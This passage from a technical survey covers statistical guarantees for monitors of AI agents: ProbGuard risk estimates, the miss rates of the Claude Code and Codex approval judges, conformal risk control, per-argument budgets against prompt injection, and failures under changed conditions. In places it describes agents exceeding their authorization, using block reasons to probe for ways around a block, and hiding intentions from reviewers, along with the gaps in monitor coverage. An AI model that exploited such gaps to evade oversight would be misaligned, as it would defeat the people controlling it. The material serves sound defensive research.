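ProbGuard then counts how often the robot moves from one state to another in recorded runs. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off before 184 recorded moves, and 31 of these turned the stove on, or about 17%. Because a short record may lack some possible moves, ProbGuard can add one to the count of every move that makes physical sense. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of moves from state $i$ to state $j$, $n_i$ is the number of all moves from $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of states that can follow $i$, the estimated probability is

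$$\hat{P}_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}$$

These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. The risk $r_i$ of ever reaching an unsafe state from state $i$ follows from

$$r_i = \sum_j \hat{P}_{ij}\, r_j$$

with $r = 1$ for an unsafe state. For example, suppose a robot that has left the stove on has a 70% chance of returning at the next step, a 20% chance of staying away within the limit and a 10% chance of exceeding it. If returning ends the danger, then $r = 0.1 + 0.2r$, so the risk is 12.5%. A monitor that requires a 90% chance of staying safe would intervene now, either by stopping the robot or by adding a warning to the model's prompt.

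The researchers tested both responses on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

ProbGuard has the same trade-off as a judge. In seven driving scenarios, an alarm threshold of 30% gave a warning before every violation and no false alarms, but the warnings came only 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before the violation. Raising the threshold to 70% extended the longest warning to 38.66 seconds but set off an alarm on every safe drive.

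The method guarantees, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the estimated probability of staying safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household models need between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. The driving models need 185 to 1,016 runs for a weaker guarantee that covers only the property the monitor checks. The researchers used 30 runs per scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the monitors they tested.

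Even with enough runs, the guarantee depends on the chosen facts capturing everything relevant. If the robot is more likely to forget the stove after switching tasks twice, and the chosen facts don't include task switches, more data won't correct the estimate. Ray's point about blocked agents also applies here, because the recorded runs don't show how the robot behaves after a warning.

### Error rates in two coding products

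Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user to approve most commands. In auto mode, a judge decides whether to approve them instead. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge with two stages. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project bypass it. For other actions, a fast first stage answers yes or no and leans toward blocking. A second stage reasons at length about any action the first one flags.

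| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks among 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorized | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false blocks but releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

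The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Adding those made it worse at catching unauthorized actions. Anthropic suspects that the agent's account influenced the judge. This result is consistent with Theorem 2, which is about the best possible use of information.

A monitor with a 17% miss rate can still catch more than the people it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among their approval prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. After 50 or more prompts, their refusal rate fell to about 5%. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

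The main benefit for users is fewer interruptions, since they had been approving 97% of the prompts anyway. Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though the people who chose auto mode may already have been more productive.

Outside tests have given very different error rates. When Apollo Research attacked the judge with synthetic cases, the judge's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had earlier found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far when requests left the target or scale of the action unclear. More than a third of the actions that changed anything were file edits that bypassed the judge. Among the actions it did check, the judge missed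 70% of the violations and blocked 32% of the acceptable actions. A developer who copied the 17% figure into an envelope would therefore also have to include the conditions under which Anthropic measured it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access, and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and the reviewer rejected 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. Sessions stop for approval about 200 times less often than with manual review.

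On synthetic tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of the actions that exceeded the user's request and 0.7% of the attacks that used planted instructions. It approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved, but users approve almost everything, so this agreement doesn't establish that the approvals were right.

Claude Code and Codex both tell the agent why an action was blocked, and the agent often finds an acceptable alternative. An agent could also use the reason to look for a way around the block, so Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Codex stops after repeated denials. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could still write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

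## Conformal prediction and risk control for single actions

A developer who relies on a judge has to choose the score at which the monitor starts blocking. Conformal methods choose that threshold from labeled examples and give a proven bound on the resulting error rate. The proof makes no assumptions about how the model or the judge works, so these methods suit language models well. But the bound applies only to the average error rate, and only for cases like the labeled ones.

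### Building a prediction set

Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence scores, which may be badly wrong, into sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration set of labeled examples held back from training (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*).

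The toy customer-support agent has four possible next actions. Suppose a person has recorded the right action for 99 past requests, and the developer accepts an error rate α of 10%.

1. For each of the 99 requests, compute a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right action. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Find the rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Here it is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
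4. For a new request, put every action whose score is at or below the threshold into the prediction set.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set contains every action with a probability of at least 0.15. At a temperature of 1, it contains only looking up the order (0.637) and escalating the case (0.202). The developer could let the agent act alone when the set has one action and ask a person when it has more.

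The new request also has a score, but nobody can compute it without knowing the right action. If the request comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the score is at or below the threshold, so the set contains the right action.

This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. If the scores were random noise, the sets would still contain the right action 90% of the time, but they would include about 3.6 of the four actions on average, too many to be useful.

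### What the 90% averages over

The guarantee is an average over requests, so it doesn't hold for each prompt or group of users. Suppose 90% of requests are in English and 10% are in Spanish, and the sets always contain the right action for English requests and never for Spanish ones. The overall rate is still 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates use a similar example with two groups of people, and note that no method can guarantee 90% for every input in the most general case. A developer can calibrate separately for groups that are easy to identify, such as languages, if each has enough examples.

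The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. With any one set of 99 examples, the true rate will usually be between 83% and 95%. With 1,000 examples, it will typically be between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about that many.

Free text is harder because there is no list of possible answers to choose from. Wang, Fan and Wang (2025) point out in *SAFER* that a model may never produce an acceptable answer, however many times one samples it. Their method uses the calibration questions to find how many answers to sample, and abstains if even the maximum number would too often include no acceptable answer. It then discards the most uncertain answers. In a test on trivia questions, allowing a 5% risk at each of the two stages gave a combined limit of 9.75%. Across five models, the final answer sets lacked a correct answer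 7.7% to 8.9% of the time.

A set of five answers is useful to a person who can choose among them, but an agent that has to send one email can't send five drafts. A monitor therefore needs a method that controls a decision instead of producing a set.

### Choosing which actions to allow

Conformal risk control keeps the expected value of a loss within a risk budget α, the highest failure rate the operator accepts. The loss is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how bad an outcome is. For a monitor, it can be 1 if the monitor allows an action that breaks the rule, and 0 otherwise. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the method reduces to split conformal prediction when the loss is 1 if a prediction set misses the right answer, and 0 otherwise.

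Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply this to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model gives every proposed action a risk score, and the system executes the action only if the score is at or below a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer takes $n$ labeled actions and counts the violations $k$ that each possible threshold would allow. The system uses the highest threshold for which

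$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 199 labeled actions and a budget of 2%, $(k+1)/200$ can be at most 0.02, so the threshold can let through at most three of the violations in the calibration set. Suppose the payments assistant's judge scores 199 labeled emails from 0 to 100, and the four lowest-scoring violations get 12, 31, 38 and 44. The threshold can be as high as 43, because a threshold of 44 would let through a fourth violation and raise $(k+1)/200$ to 2.5%.

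Adding 1 to the numerator counts the next action as a violation that the monitor allows. If the developer also knew the next action's label, they could choose the loosest threshold that allowed at most four violations among all 200 actions. The average loss over the 200 would then be at most 2%, and so would the next action's expected loss, since the next action is equally likely to be any of the 200. The real threshold is never looser than this one, because it already counts the next action as one of the four allowed violations.

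That last step requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Blocking more emails can't let more violations through, so the monitor's loss meets this requirement, but some natural measures don't. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) filters the claims in a model's description of an image and measures the share of the remaining claims that are false. If one of four claims is false and the filter removes a true one, that share rises from 25% to 33%, so the method uses a different statistical bound. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the original guarantee to such cases if the procedure is stable, meaning roughly that one more example would barely change its result.

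The method also requires a safest option that always meets the budget, an assumption that *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) restates. A monitor has one because it can block every action. It must do so when the budget is below $1/(n+1)$, which is the left side of the rule when no violations are allowed. With 40 labeled actions this minimum is 2.4%, so a 2% budget would mean blocking every action. The assistant's limit of 1 leak in 1,000 needs at least 999 labeled emails, and with exactly 999 the threshold could not allow any violations among them.

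### Cases that could be shuffled

These proofs assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration cases and the new case would not change their joint probability. If someone removed the dates from the 199 labeled emails and the new one and mixed them up, an observer could only guess which one was new.

Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but *CARE* (2026) notes that conformal risk control doesn't need independence. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally probable, but they aren't independent, since dealing an ace makes the next card less likely to be an ace.

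Ordinary development decisions can break this assumption. If a developer tunes the judge on the calibration emails, its scores will look better on those emails than on new ones. The calibration messages might be written by staff, while the real users are patients. If the developer collected the labeled actions without a monitor running, the data will not include what the agent tries after a block, which Ray found can be quite different from its first attempt. An attacker can also break the assumption by learning which messages pass and sending more like them.

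The safest procedure is to freeze the model, the judge and the surrounding software, draw cases at random from the stream the monitor will receive, label them, and only then compute the threshold. This covers only single actions under unchanged conditions, so long runs and changing conditions need further methods.

### What the budget divides by

A 2% budget limits violations as a share of all the actions the agent proposes, including those the monitor blocks. It can therefore be a weak limit when few proposed actions are violations. In the earlier example, 100 of the assistant's 10,000 proposed emails (1%) contained personal data, so a monitor that allowed every email would meet a 2% budget.

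A monitor that blocks nearly everything can also meet the budget even if many of the actions it allows are violations. If it blocks 900 of 1,000 proposed actions and 20 of the 100 it allows are violations, the violation rate is 2% of proposed actions but 20% of executed ones. Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as limiting harm to 1% of autonomous actions, but their formula averages the loss over all proposed actions, including blocked ones.

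A developer who wants to bound the miss rate, the share of violations the monitor allows, can calibrate on violations alone. The same rule then applies with 199 labeled violations instead of 199 labeled actions. But violations are rare, so collecting that many takes much more work, and artificial violations may not resemble those that occur in use.

Feng and colleagues tested their system on 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks that people had written. On the harmful tasks, 4.4% of its steps were harmful, compared with 3.6% for the phone agent AutoGLM with no safeguard. Its main advantage was that it intervened correctly on 80% of those tasks, compared with 44% for AutoGLM. Its rate of unnecessary interruptions was 19% on the harmful tasks but 0.4% on the harmless ones.

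The conformal guarantee doesn't cover the results on these 300 tasks because the calibration data came from a different source. In a separate test on 1,075 held-out cases, the calibrated threshold kept the system within the 5% budget.

### A separate budget for each kind of argument

A tool call has several arguments, and some matter much more than others. If an agent pays an emailed invoice, the email may reasonably supply the amount, but hidden text in it must not change which account receives the money. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) shows how a single risk budget for all arguments can fail to protect the account number.

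They sort arguments, which they call fields, into roles, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command and content. A field is violated when untrusted text changes its value against the user's intent. If role $r$ makes up a share $p_r$ of all fields and the overall violation rate is at most α, then the rate within that role can be as high as

$$\frac{\alpha}{p_r}$$

Targets made up about 12% of the fields in the data. A 1% budget allows 10 violations in 1,000 fields, and all 10 could be among the 120 targets, or about 8% of them. Violations were concentrated in targets in this way on the InjecAgent benchmark. With a 10% budget, only 2.9% of all fields were violated and allowed, but the attacker succeeded in every target field it attacked.

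The remedy is to give each role its own calibration set, threshold and budget. The score proposed for deployment is a field's similarity to the untrusted text minus its similarity to the user's request. If the score is too high, the monitor restores a trusted value where possible and otherwise blocks the field.

With a 1% budget for targets, violations in target fields were between 0.0% and 0.3% for the six models tested. But the agents completed only 9.4% to 14.9% of their tasks when the monitor rejected the flagged calls. Methods with one threshold for all fields either exceeded the budget, with violation rates of up to 21.2%, or reduced one model's task completion to 0.4%. This comparison used a diagnostic score computed from the attacker's actual instructions, which no real monitor would have.

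The next table uses the deployable score, averaged over the six models. The fixed threshold imitates PACT, an earlier defense that checks each argument.

| Defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if trusted values are restored | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Fixed threshold | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
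| One budget for all fields | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| A budget for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The fixed threshold stopped nearly as many attacks and interfered far less, so it would be the better choice for many developers under these conditions. The separate budgets add a limit that the developer can set, with a proof when exchangeability holds. Rahman and colleagues computed these results from recorded runs, so the table doesn't reflect how an agent would respond to a blocked call.

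The minimum budget of $1/(n+1)$ now applies to each role separately. The calibration sets contained 145 to 531 target fields per model, enough for a 1% budget. Credentials, such as passwords, appeared only 0 to 22 times, and their average minimum budget ranged from 6.7% to 63.6% across models. Rahman and colleagues therefore combined credentials with targets and commands to get a group large enough for a 1% budget. But the group's violations could all be among the credentials, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. All six models together had about 91 credential fields, while a 1% limit with 95% confidence needs about 300, the same number as for clean test runs.

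One episode can also contain several fields of the same role. Ten recipients from one email thread provide less information than ten from separate threads, so counting them all can make the calibration set seem larger than it is. Rahman and colleagues count them all in their main results but recommend using one random field or one combined result per episode when such repeats are common.

Their guarantee covers only the values in the fields, so an agent could choose the wrong tool, skip a necessary step or act in the wrong order even if every value is acceptable.

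### How much the system must withhold

If a model's average error μ exceeds the error budget α, no threshold can meet the budget unless the system withholds some outputs. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much it must withhold. This budget applies only to the outputs the system releases, unlike the one in the phone agents' formula.

Suppose the system releases a share $p$ of its outputs. Those contribute at most $\alpha p$ to the average error. The outputs it withholds contribute at most $1-p$, which would mean that every one of them was completely wrong. So μ is at most $\alpha p + (1-p)$, and the share withheld must satisfy

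$$1-p \ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

With an average error of 24% and a budget of 10%, the system must withhold at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of its answers. For example, if 240 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the system withholds 156 of them, 84 of the remaining 844 are wrong, which is just under 10%. This works only if all 156 withheld answers are wrong. A real score will mark some correct answers as doubtful, so the system will have to withhold more.

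The 24% error came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model finding names of people, places and organizations in news text. A 3-billion-parameter version had an error of 42% and would have to withhold at least 35.6% of its answers. A developer can do this calculation before building anything else, because it needs only an estimate of the average error on labeled examples.

If 1% of the assistant's emails contain personal data and the budget is 0.1% of the emails it sends, a perfect judge would block the minimum, about 90 of 10,000. The imaginary judge from the earlier threshold table makes mistakes, so it had to block 585 to reach about the same rate.

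Kotte then tested how often a guarantee was possible in practice, using 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error budget, with budgets of 20% or less. The models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the tasks were finding names, answering questions, classifying and extracting data into a fixed format. A combination counted as certified if a statistical bound could show, with 90% confidence, that some threshold kept the error rate of released outputs within the budget.

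| Bound | Configurations certified | Outputs withheld in the 51 cases all three certified | Certified with 10% of the data used for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, which ignores how much errors vary | 51 (7.1%) | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Bernstein, which uses their variance | 72 (10.1%) | 6.9% | 1.9% |
| Betting, which tests the errors one at a time | 80 (11.2%) | 6.2% | 4.2% |

None of the certified configurations exceeded its budget on the test data. But almost nine in ten configurations could not be certified, even with the best bound. Of the 80 that were certified, 72 were among the 88 configurations whose errors varied least. Data extraction, with an average error of about 3%, was easy to certify without withholding anything. One set of factual questions had an average error of 80%, and no configuration for it was certified.

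Looser error budgets helped only somewhat. With a 40% budget, the best bound certified 28% of the configurations for finding names and 13% of those for answering questions. Combining several confidence scores never certified a configuration that one of the scores couldn't certify alone. A developer whose model fails this test will probably gain more from a better model or a narrower task than from a more sophisticated bound.

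### One calibration set, not the average

Kotte's certificates hold with high confidence, whereas the conformal risk control rule with $(k+1)/(n+1)$ bounds the expected loss over both the next action and the random choice of calibration set. A developer has only one calibration set and will use its threshold thousands of times, and the expected loss at that threshold may exceed the bound.

For the monitor with 199 labeled emails and a 2% budget, the true violation rate averages exactly 2% over all possible calibration sets, but it is above 2% for about 44% of them and above 3.8% for about 5%. This holds if the emails are independent, the judge's scores have no ties, and violations are common enough for the threshold to matter.

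A high-confidence guarantee has the form

$$\Pr(\text{true violation rate} \le \alpha) \ge 1-\delta$$

where δ is the accepted chance of drawing a misleading calibration set. With δ = 5%, the monitor could allow none of the violations among the 199 emails. Allowing even one would raise the upper limit on the true rate to about 2.4%. The threshold would therefore have to be lower, and more harmless emails would be blocked.

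| | Expected risk at most 2% | At most 2% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Violations allowed among 199 labeled emails | 3 | 0 |
| Labeled emails needed for a 0.1% budget | 999 | About 3,000 |
| What can go wrong | The threshold from one calibration set may be well over budget | At most 5% of calibration sets give a threshold over budget |
| Assumption about the cases | Exchangeable | Usually independent, from one source |

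An envelope that specifies a failure rate "with 95% confidence", as the assistant's does, needs the version in the right-hand column. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this kind of guarantee for a language model that grades answers. When the model is uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still uncertain, it leaves the verdict to a person. The budget applies only to the verdicts the model gives.

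Trying many thresholds is also a problem if the method doesn't account for it, because one of them may look good by luck. Atabuzzaman and colleagues calibrated on 400 images with up to 20,000 possible thresholds. A 10% target for each threshold alone became a 17% limit when they required the bound to hold for all thresholds at once.

### The labels define the loss

Every guarantee in this section applies only to the loss the developer defined and the labels someone assigned, so it doesn't cover harm that the labels leave out. For the phone agents, Feng and colleagues labeled each step using only the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action. They excluded later events so that the risk model would not learn from information it wouldn't have in use. A tap that looks harmless but exposes a photo album three steps later would therefore be labeled safe.

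Labels often come from another model. In Atabuzzaman and colleagues' tests on detailed captions and invoices, GPT-5.4 labeled claims as true or false. A person who checked 372 of its labels agreed with 86% of them.

Random label errors usually make a monitor stricter, because most cases are acceptable and an error is therefore more likely to turn an acceptable case into a violation than the reverse. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this by flipping calibration labels on science questions. With 10% of the labels flipped, the share of questions the system answered fell from 84.9% to 8.5%, and the rate of budget violations fell from 11% to zero.

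Consistent mistakes are more dangerous because they can loosen the threshold undetected. Suppose the people who label the assistant's emails look for account numbers and addresses but don't think of medical appointments as personal data. They mark "She has dialysis until noon" and every similar email in the calibration set as acceptable. If such messages make up 3% of the emails and the monitor allows them all, the total leak rate could be 5% with a 2% budget, and a test with the same labelers would still show 2%.

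## Guarantees over many steps and changed conditions

A conformal threshold limits how often a monitor allows a bad action, but only on average and under the conditions in which the developer calibrated it. An agent may take dozens of actions in one episode, and conditions change once people start using the agent. Both problems have partial remedies, but these require more labeled data, block more actions, or depend on continued checking after release.

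### Why a limit on each action is not enough

A failure rate per action doesn't determine the rate per episode, because failures may cluster in a few episodes or be spread over many. Lin and colleagues show with a counterexample that an agent's confidence can likewise be accurate on average at each step but wrong about the run as a whole. In their tests on real runs, agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

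An agent also helps create its own inputs. If it saves a wrong address at step 3, every later step may use that address. Those steps then no longer resemble the actions a developer sampled one at a time. Blocking an action also changes the steps that follow.

### Dividing the budget

The simplest repair gives each step an equal share of the episode's budget. Ray's Theorem 4 covers an agent that takes at most $H$ steps and whose operator accepts unsafe episodes at a rate of at most $\delta$. The developer calibrates the judge's threshold on labeled violations so that its expected miss rate is at most $\delta/H$. Then

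$$\Pr(\text{unsafe episode}) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} \Pr(\text{violation allowed at step } t) \;\le\; H \cdot \frac{\delta}{H} = \delta$$

The first inequality holds regardless of how the failures depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The second allows for the worst case, in which the agent proposes a violation at every step. If only 1% of proposals are violations, the real risk may be a hundredth of the bound. But a developer can't safely rely on this lower figure, because the share of violations depends on the agent and may rise after a proposal is blocked.

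If a 5% budget is split evenly over 20 steps, each step gets 0.25%. The calibration set then needs at least 399 labeled violations, and with exactly 399 the threshold can't allow any of them. The violations the agent proposes in use, including any it proposes after an action is blocked, must also resemble those in the calibration set.

Ray's own calibration test had far fewer examples. It used the 97 user requests and 35 attackers' instructions that the 23 judges had scored, half for calibration and half for testing. At a 5% budget, every judge's threshold blocked everything. This was unavoidable, because half of 35 violations is 17 or 18, and a threshold calibrated on 18 examples must block everything when the budget is below 1/19, or about 5.3%. At a 10% budget, the threshold for Gemma 2 missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of acceptable requests. At 20%, it missed about 14% of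 violations, and there were too few examples to rule out a true miss rate of 26%.

These budgets were for a single decision. If an agent takes ten steps, a 10% budget for the whole run leaves 1% per step, which requires at least 99 labeled violations.

### Calibrating on whole episodes

The developer can avoid dividing the budget by treating each episode as one case. Ray's appendix reduces a labeled episode to one number, the lowest judge score among its violations. The monitor allows anything that scores below the threshold, so the episode is unsafe exactly when this number is below the threshold. An episode without violations is safe at any threshold.

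The usual conformal rule then applies to episodes instead of actions. With 199 labeled episodes and a 5% risk limit, the threshold can leave at most nine of them unsafe, since (9 + 1)/200 is 5%.

| | Dividing the budget | Calibrating on whole episodes |
|---|---|---|
| One calibration case | A violating action | A complete episode |
| Fewest cases for a 5% budget over 20 steps | 399 | 19 |
| Fewest cases for a 0.1% budget over 20 steps | 19,999 | 999 |
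| What the cases must resemble | The violations proposed at each step in use | The whole episodes that occur in use |

Whole episodes are the better unit if the developer can get them. Labeling every step in 19 episodes means labeling only 380 actions, whereas finding 399 violations means labeling about 40,000 actions if 1% of actions are violations.

Recorded episodes don't show what the agent would have proposed next if a stricter threshold had blocked more of its actions. A sounder procedure is to choose the threshold on one set of episodes, freeze it, and run new episodes with the monitor switched on. The numbers in the table are also for expected risk, so the payments assistant would still need its 3,000 clean episodes.

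### Certificates for fixed chains

A system with a fixed sequence of stages is easier to certify than an agent that chooses its own next step. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) studies a two-stage system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the variant of any attack. Each stage produces a conformal prediction set, and a run counts as covered only if both sets contain the right label.

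Li splits a 10% allowed error rate equally between the stages. Across six open models and two datasets, both prediction sets contained the right label in 92.7% of runs on average, against a target of 90%. The method suits stages from different vendors because nobody has to recalibrate them together.

Splitting is wasteful when the same inputs defeat both stages. For failures $E_1$ and $E_2$,

$$\Pr(E_1 \text{ or } E_2) = \Pr(E_1) + \Pr(E_2) - \Pr(E_1 \text{ and } E_2)$$

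so a developer who can prove that the failures overlap can subtract the overlap. The proof takes labeled cases that went through both stages. With enough of them, directly counting the runs in which either stage failed gave a bound 13.7% tighter than splitting, but with too few the bound was looser. Combining separate certificates for the stages with a bound on their overlap gained only 0.6% on average. For most developers, that is hardly worth the extra audit.

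Subtracting every pairwise overlap can also underestimate the risk when there are three or more stages. If three stages always fail together, on 5% of inputs, their failure rates add up to 15% and so do the three pairwise overlaps, so the subtraction gives a risk of zero when the true risk is 5%. Li proves that subtracting only enough overlaps to link the stages in a tree is always valid. In this example, that means subtracting two overlaps, which gives the correct 5%. Li didn't test any of this on a chain of more than two stages.

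In a model cascade, a cheap model answers first and passes the query to a more expensive one if its confidence is too low. In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) calibrate on queries and measure the share of all queries for which some stage accepts a wrong answer. At most one stage accepts each query, so the stages' shares add up exactly to this total. As with the phone agents' budget, a stage that accepts few answers can have a small share even if its error rate among those answers is high.

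The method freezes the thresholds and runs the cascade on new labeled queries, with a separate set of 318 or 384 for each stage. A stage passes if the number of wrong answers it accepted meets the $(k+1)/(n+1)$ rule used for single actions, with the stage's share of the budget as the limit. The cascade goes into use only if every stage passes. The proof assumes that these queries and future ones are exchangeable. Sun and colleagues leave changing conditions and queries that depend on earlier ones to future work.

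The main results use a budget of 45%, at which the cascade passed on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Wrong answers accepted in the test | Smallest budget tried that passed | Accuracy of the cascade | Accuracy of its middle model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 16.7% | 35% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K (school math) | 23.7% | 30% | 75.3% | 86.7% |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 35.0% | 40% | 65.0% | 69.3% |

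A limit of 45% wrong answers is far too loose for most uses. The middle model alone was also more accurate and cheaper than the cascade on every benchmark. The checks still help find the weak stage. On MMLU at a 30% budget, the first and second models used about 2 and 2.6 times their shares, respectively, while the third stayed well within its own.

The guarantee also leaves out some answers that users receive. If no stage is confident enough, the cascade returns its most confident answer anyway, and the formula counts this as zero loss even when it is wrong. This happened for only 3 of 300 math questions in the test and for none of the others, but stricter thresholds would make it more common. An agent's envelope should count every action that takes effect, whichever rule released it.

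### When the cases change

All these certificates assume that the cases in use resemble the calibration cases. To test what happens when they don't, Kotte calibrated models on one dataset and deployed them on another. In one of the 16 transfers, a model calibrated on trivia questions answered a harder set of factual questions. The allowed error rate was 10%, but the models' error rates on the new data were between 40% and 84%.

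A fixed threshold exceeded the budget on 14 of the 16 transfers. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold slightly after each outcome, also did so at all seven step sizes Kotte tried. The adaptive method controls a long-run average error that counts withheld outputs as zero error, so the outputs it releases can have a much higher error rate than that average.

A better step size could not have solved this. By Kotte's earlier formula, a system with a 40% error rate must withhold at least a third of its outputs to meet a 10% budget, and one with an 84% error rate must withhold at least 82%. A third method, a monitor whose guarantee holds at every moment, certified none of the 16 transfers. It had no violations because it withholds whatever it can't certify. On easier data, where the budget was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of outputs.

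Adapting the threshold did help when conditions changed gradually. When Kotte calibrated on earlier data and tested on later data, the fixed threshold exceeded its budget in 15 of 25 cases, and the adaptive threshold exceeded its budget in 1 of 25.

An operator therefore needs to detect a sudden change, preferably without waiting for labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes an alarm that compares a classifier's most recent scores with a stored set from normal use and goes off when the two distributions differ too much. Across four classifiers and five kinds of change, the alarm detected 86.8% of the changes and did not go off on matching streams that had no change. With a window of 100 inputs, detection took about 40 inputs on average.

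These changes were easy to detect, since most of them replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. False alarms became 5.4 times as common with mixed traffic like that of a real service, until Leong reset the alarm threshold using similar traffic. Such an alarm detects a change in the scores, which does not necessarily mean that the classifier has become less accurate.

Li's system gave an even clearer warning. When Li calibrated a classifier on one dataset's traffic and deployed it on the other's, its prediction sets never contained the right label, even in a case where the model's top choice was right 78% of the time. The scores had fallen below the calibrated threshold, so 96% to 100% of the sets were empty. An operator who refers empty sets to a person would notice the problem immediately.

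### When only the context changes

A certificate can fail even if users keep asking the same questions. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated models that answered multiple-choice questions alone, then showed them the same questions with an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. For a predictor that averaged four models, prediction sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so only 76% of the time.

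Coverage fell much further on some questions than on average. Hu and Su found that, among questions the sets normally covered, coverage fell from 87% to 47% on the tenth with the lowest confidence. The damage is even harder to notice if the false conversations appear only with a chosen tenth of questions. In one test, coverage fell by 40 points on those questions but by only 4 overall. An operator should therefore track coverage separately for low-confidence cases, which requires labels for those cases.

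This matters most for systems that act without asking anyone whenever the prediction set contains a single answer. When the conversation changed the averaged predictor's top answer from right to wrong, such a system acted on a wrong answer in 12% of cases. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest single model tested, the figure was 71%.

A standard fix is to reweight the calibration cases so that those most like the new cases count more. This has no effect here because the questions are identical, so every weight is 1. (Reweighting can also fail when the inputs do change. For three of Leong's four classifiers, the program that estimated the weights separated old from new data so completely that every weight fell to its minimum.) Calibrating each model separately left three of the four models well below the 90% target.

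Calibrating on questions that came with the false conversations restored 90% coverage, but only by making the sets larger. The system then acted alone on 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% under normal conditions. The operator would also have to know in advance what kind of pressure to expect.

An agent that reads email or other agents' messages is exposed to the same problem, so a developer should calibrate it with such material in its context. For deliberate manipulation of what the judge reads, Ray's Theorem 5 gives a limit. If manipulation can raise the judge's miss rate by at most $\eta$ at any threshold, the chance of an unsafe episode is at most

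$$\delta + H\eta$$

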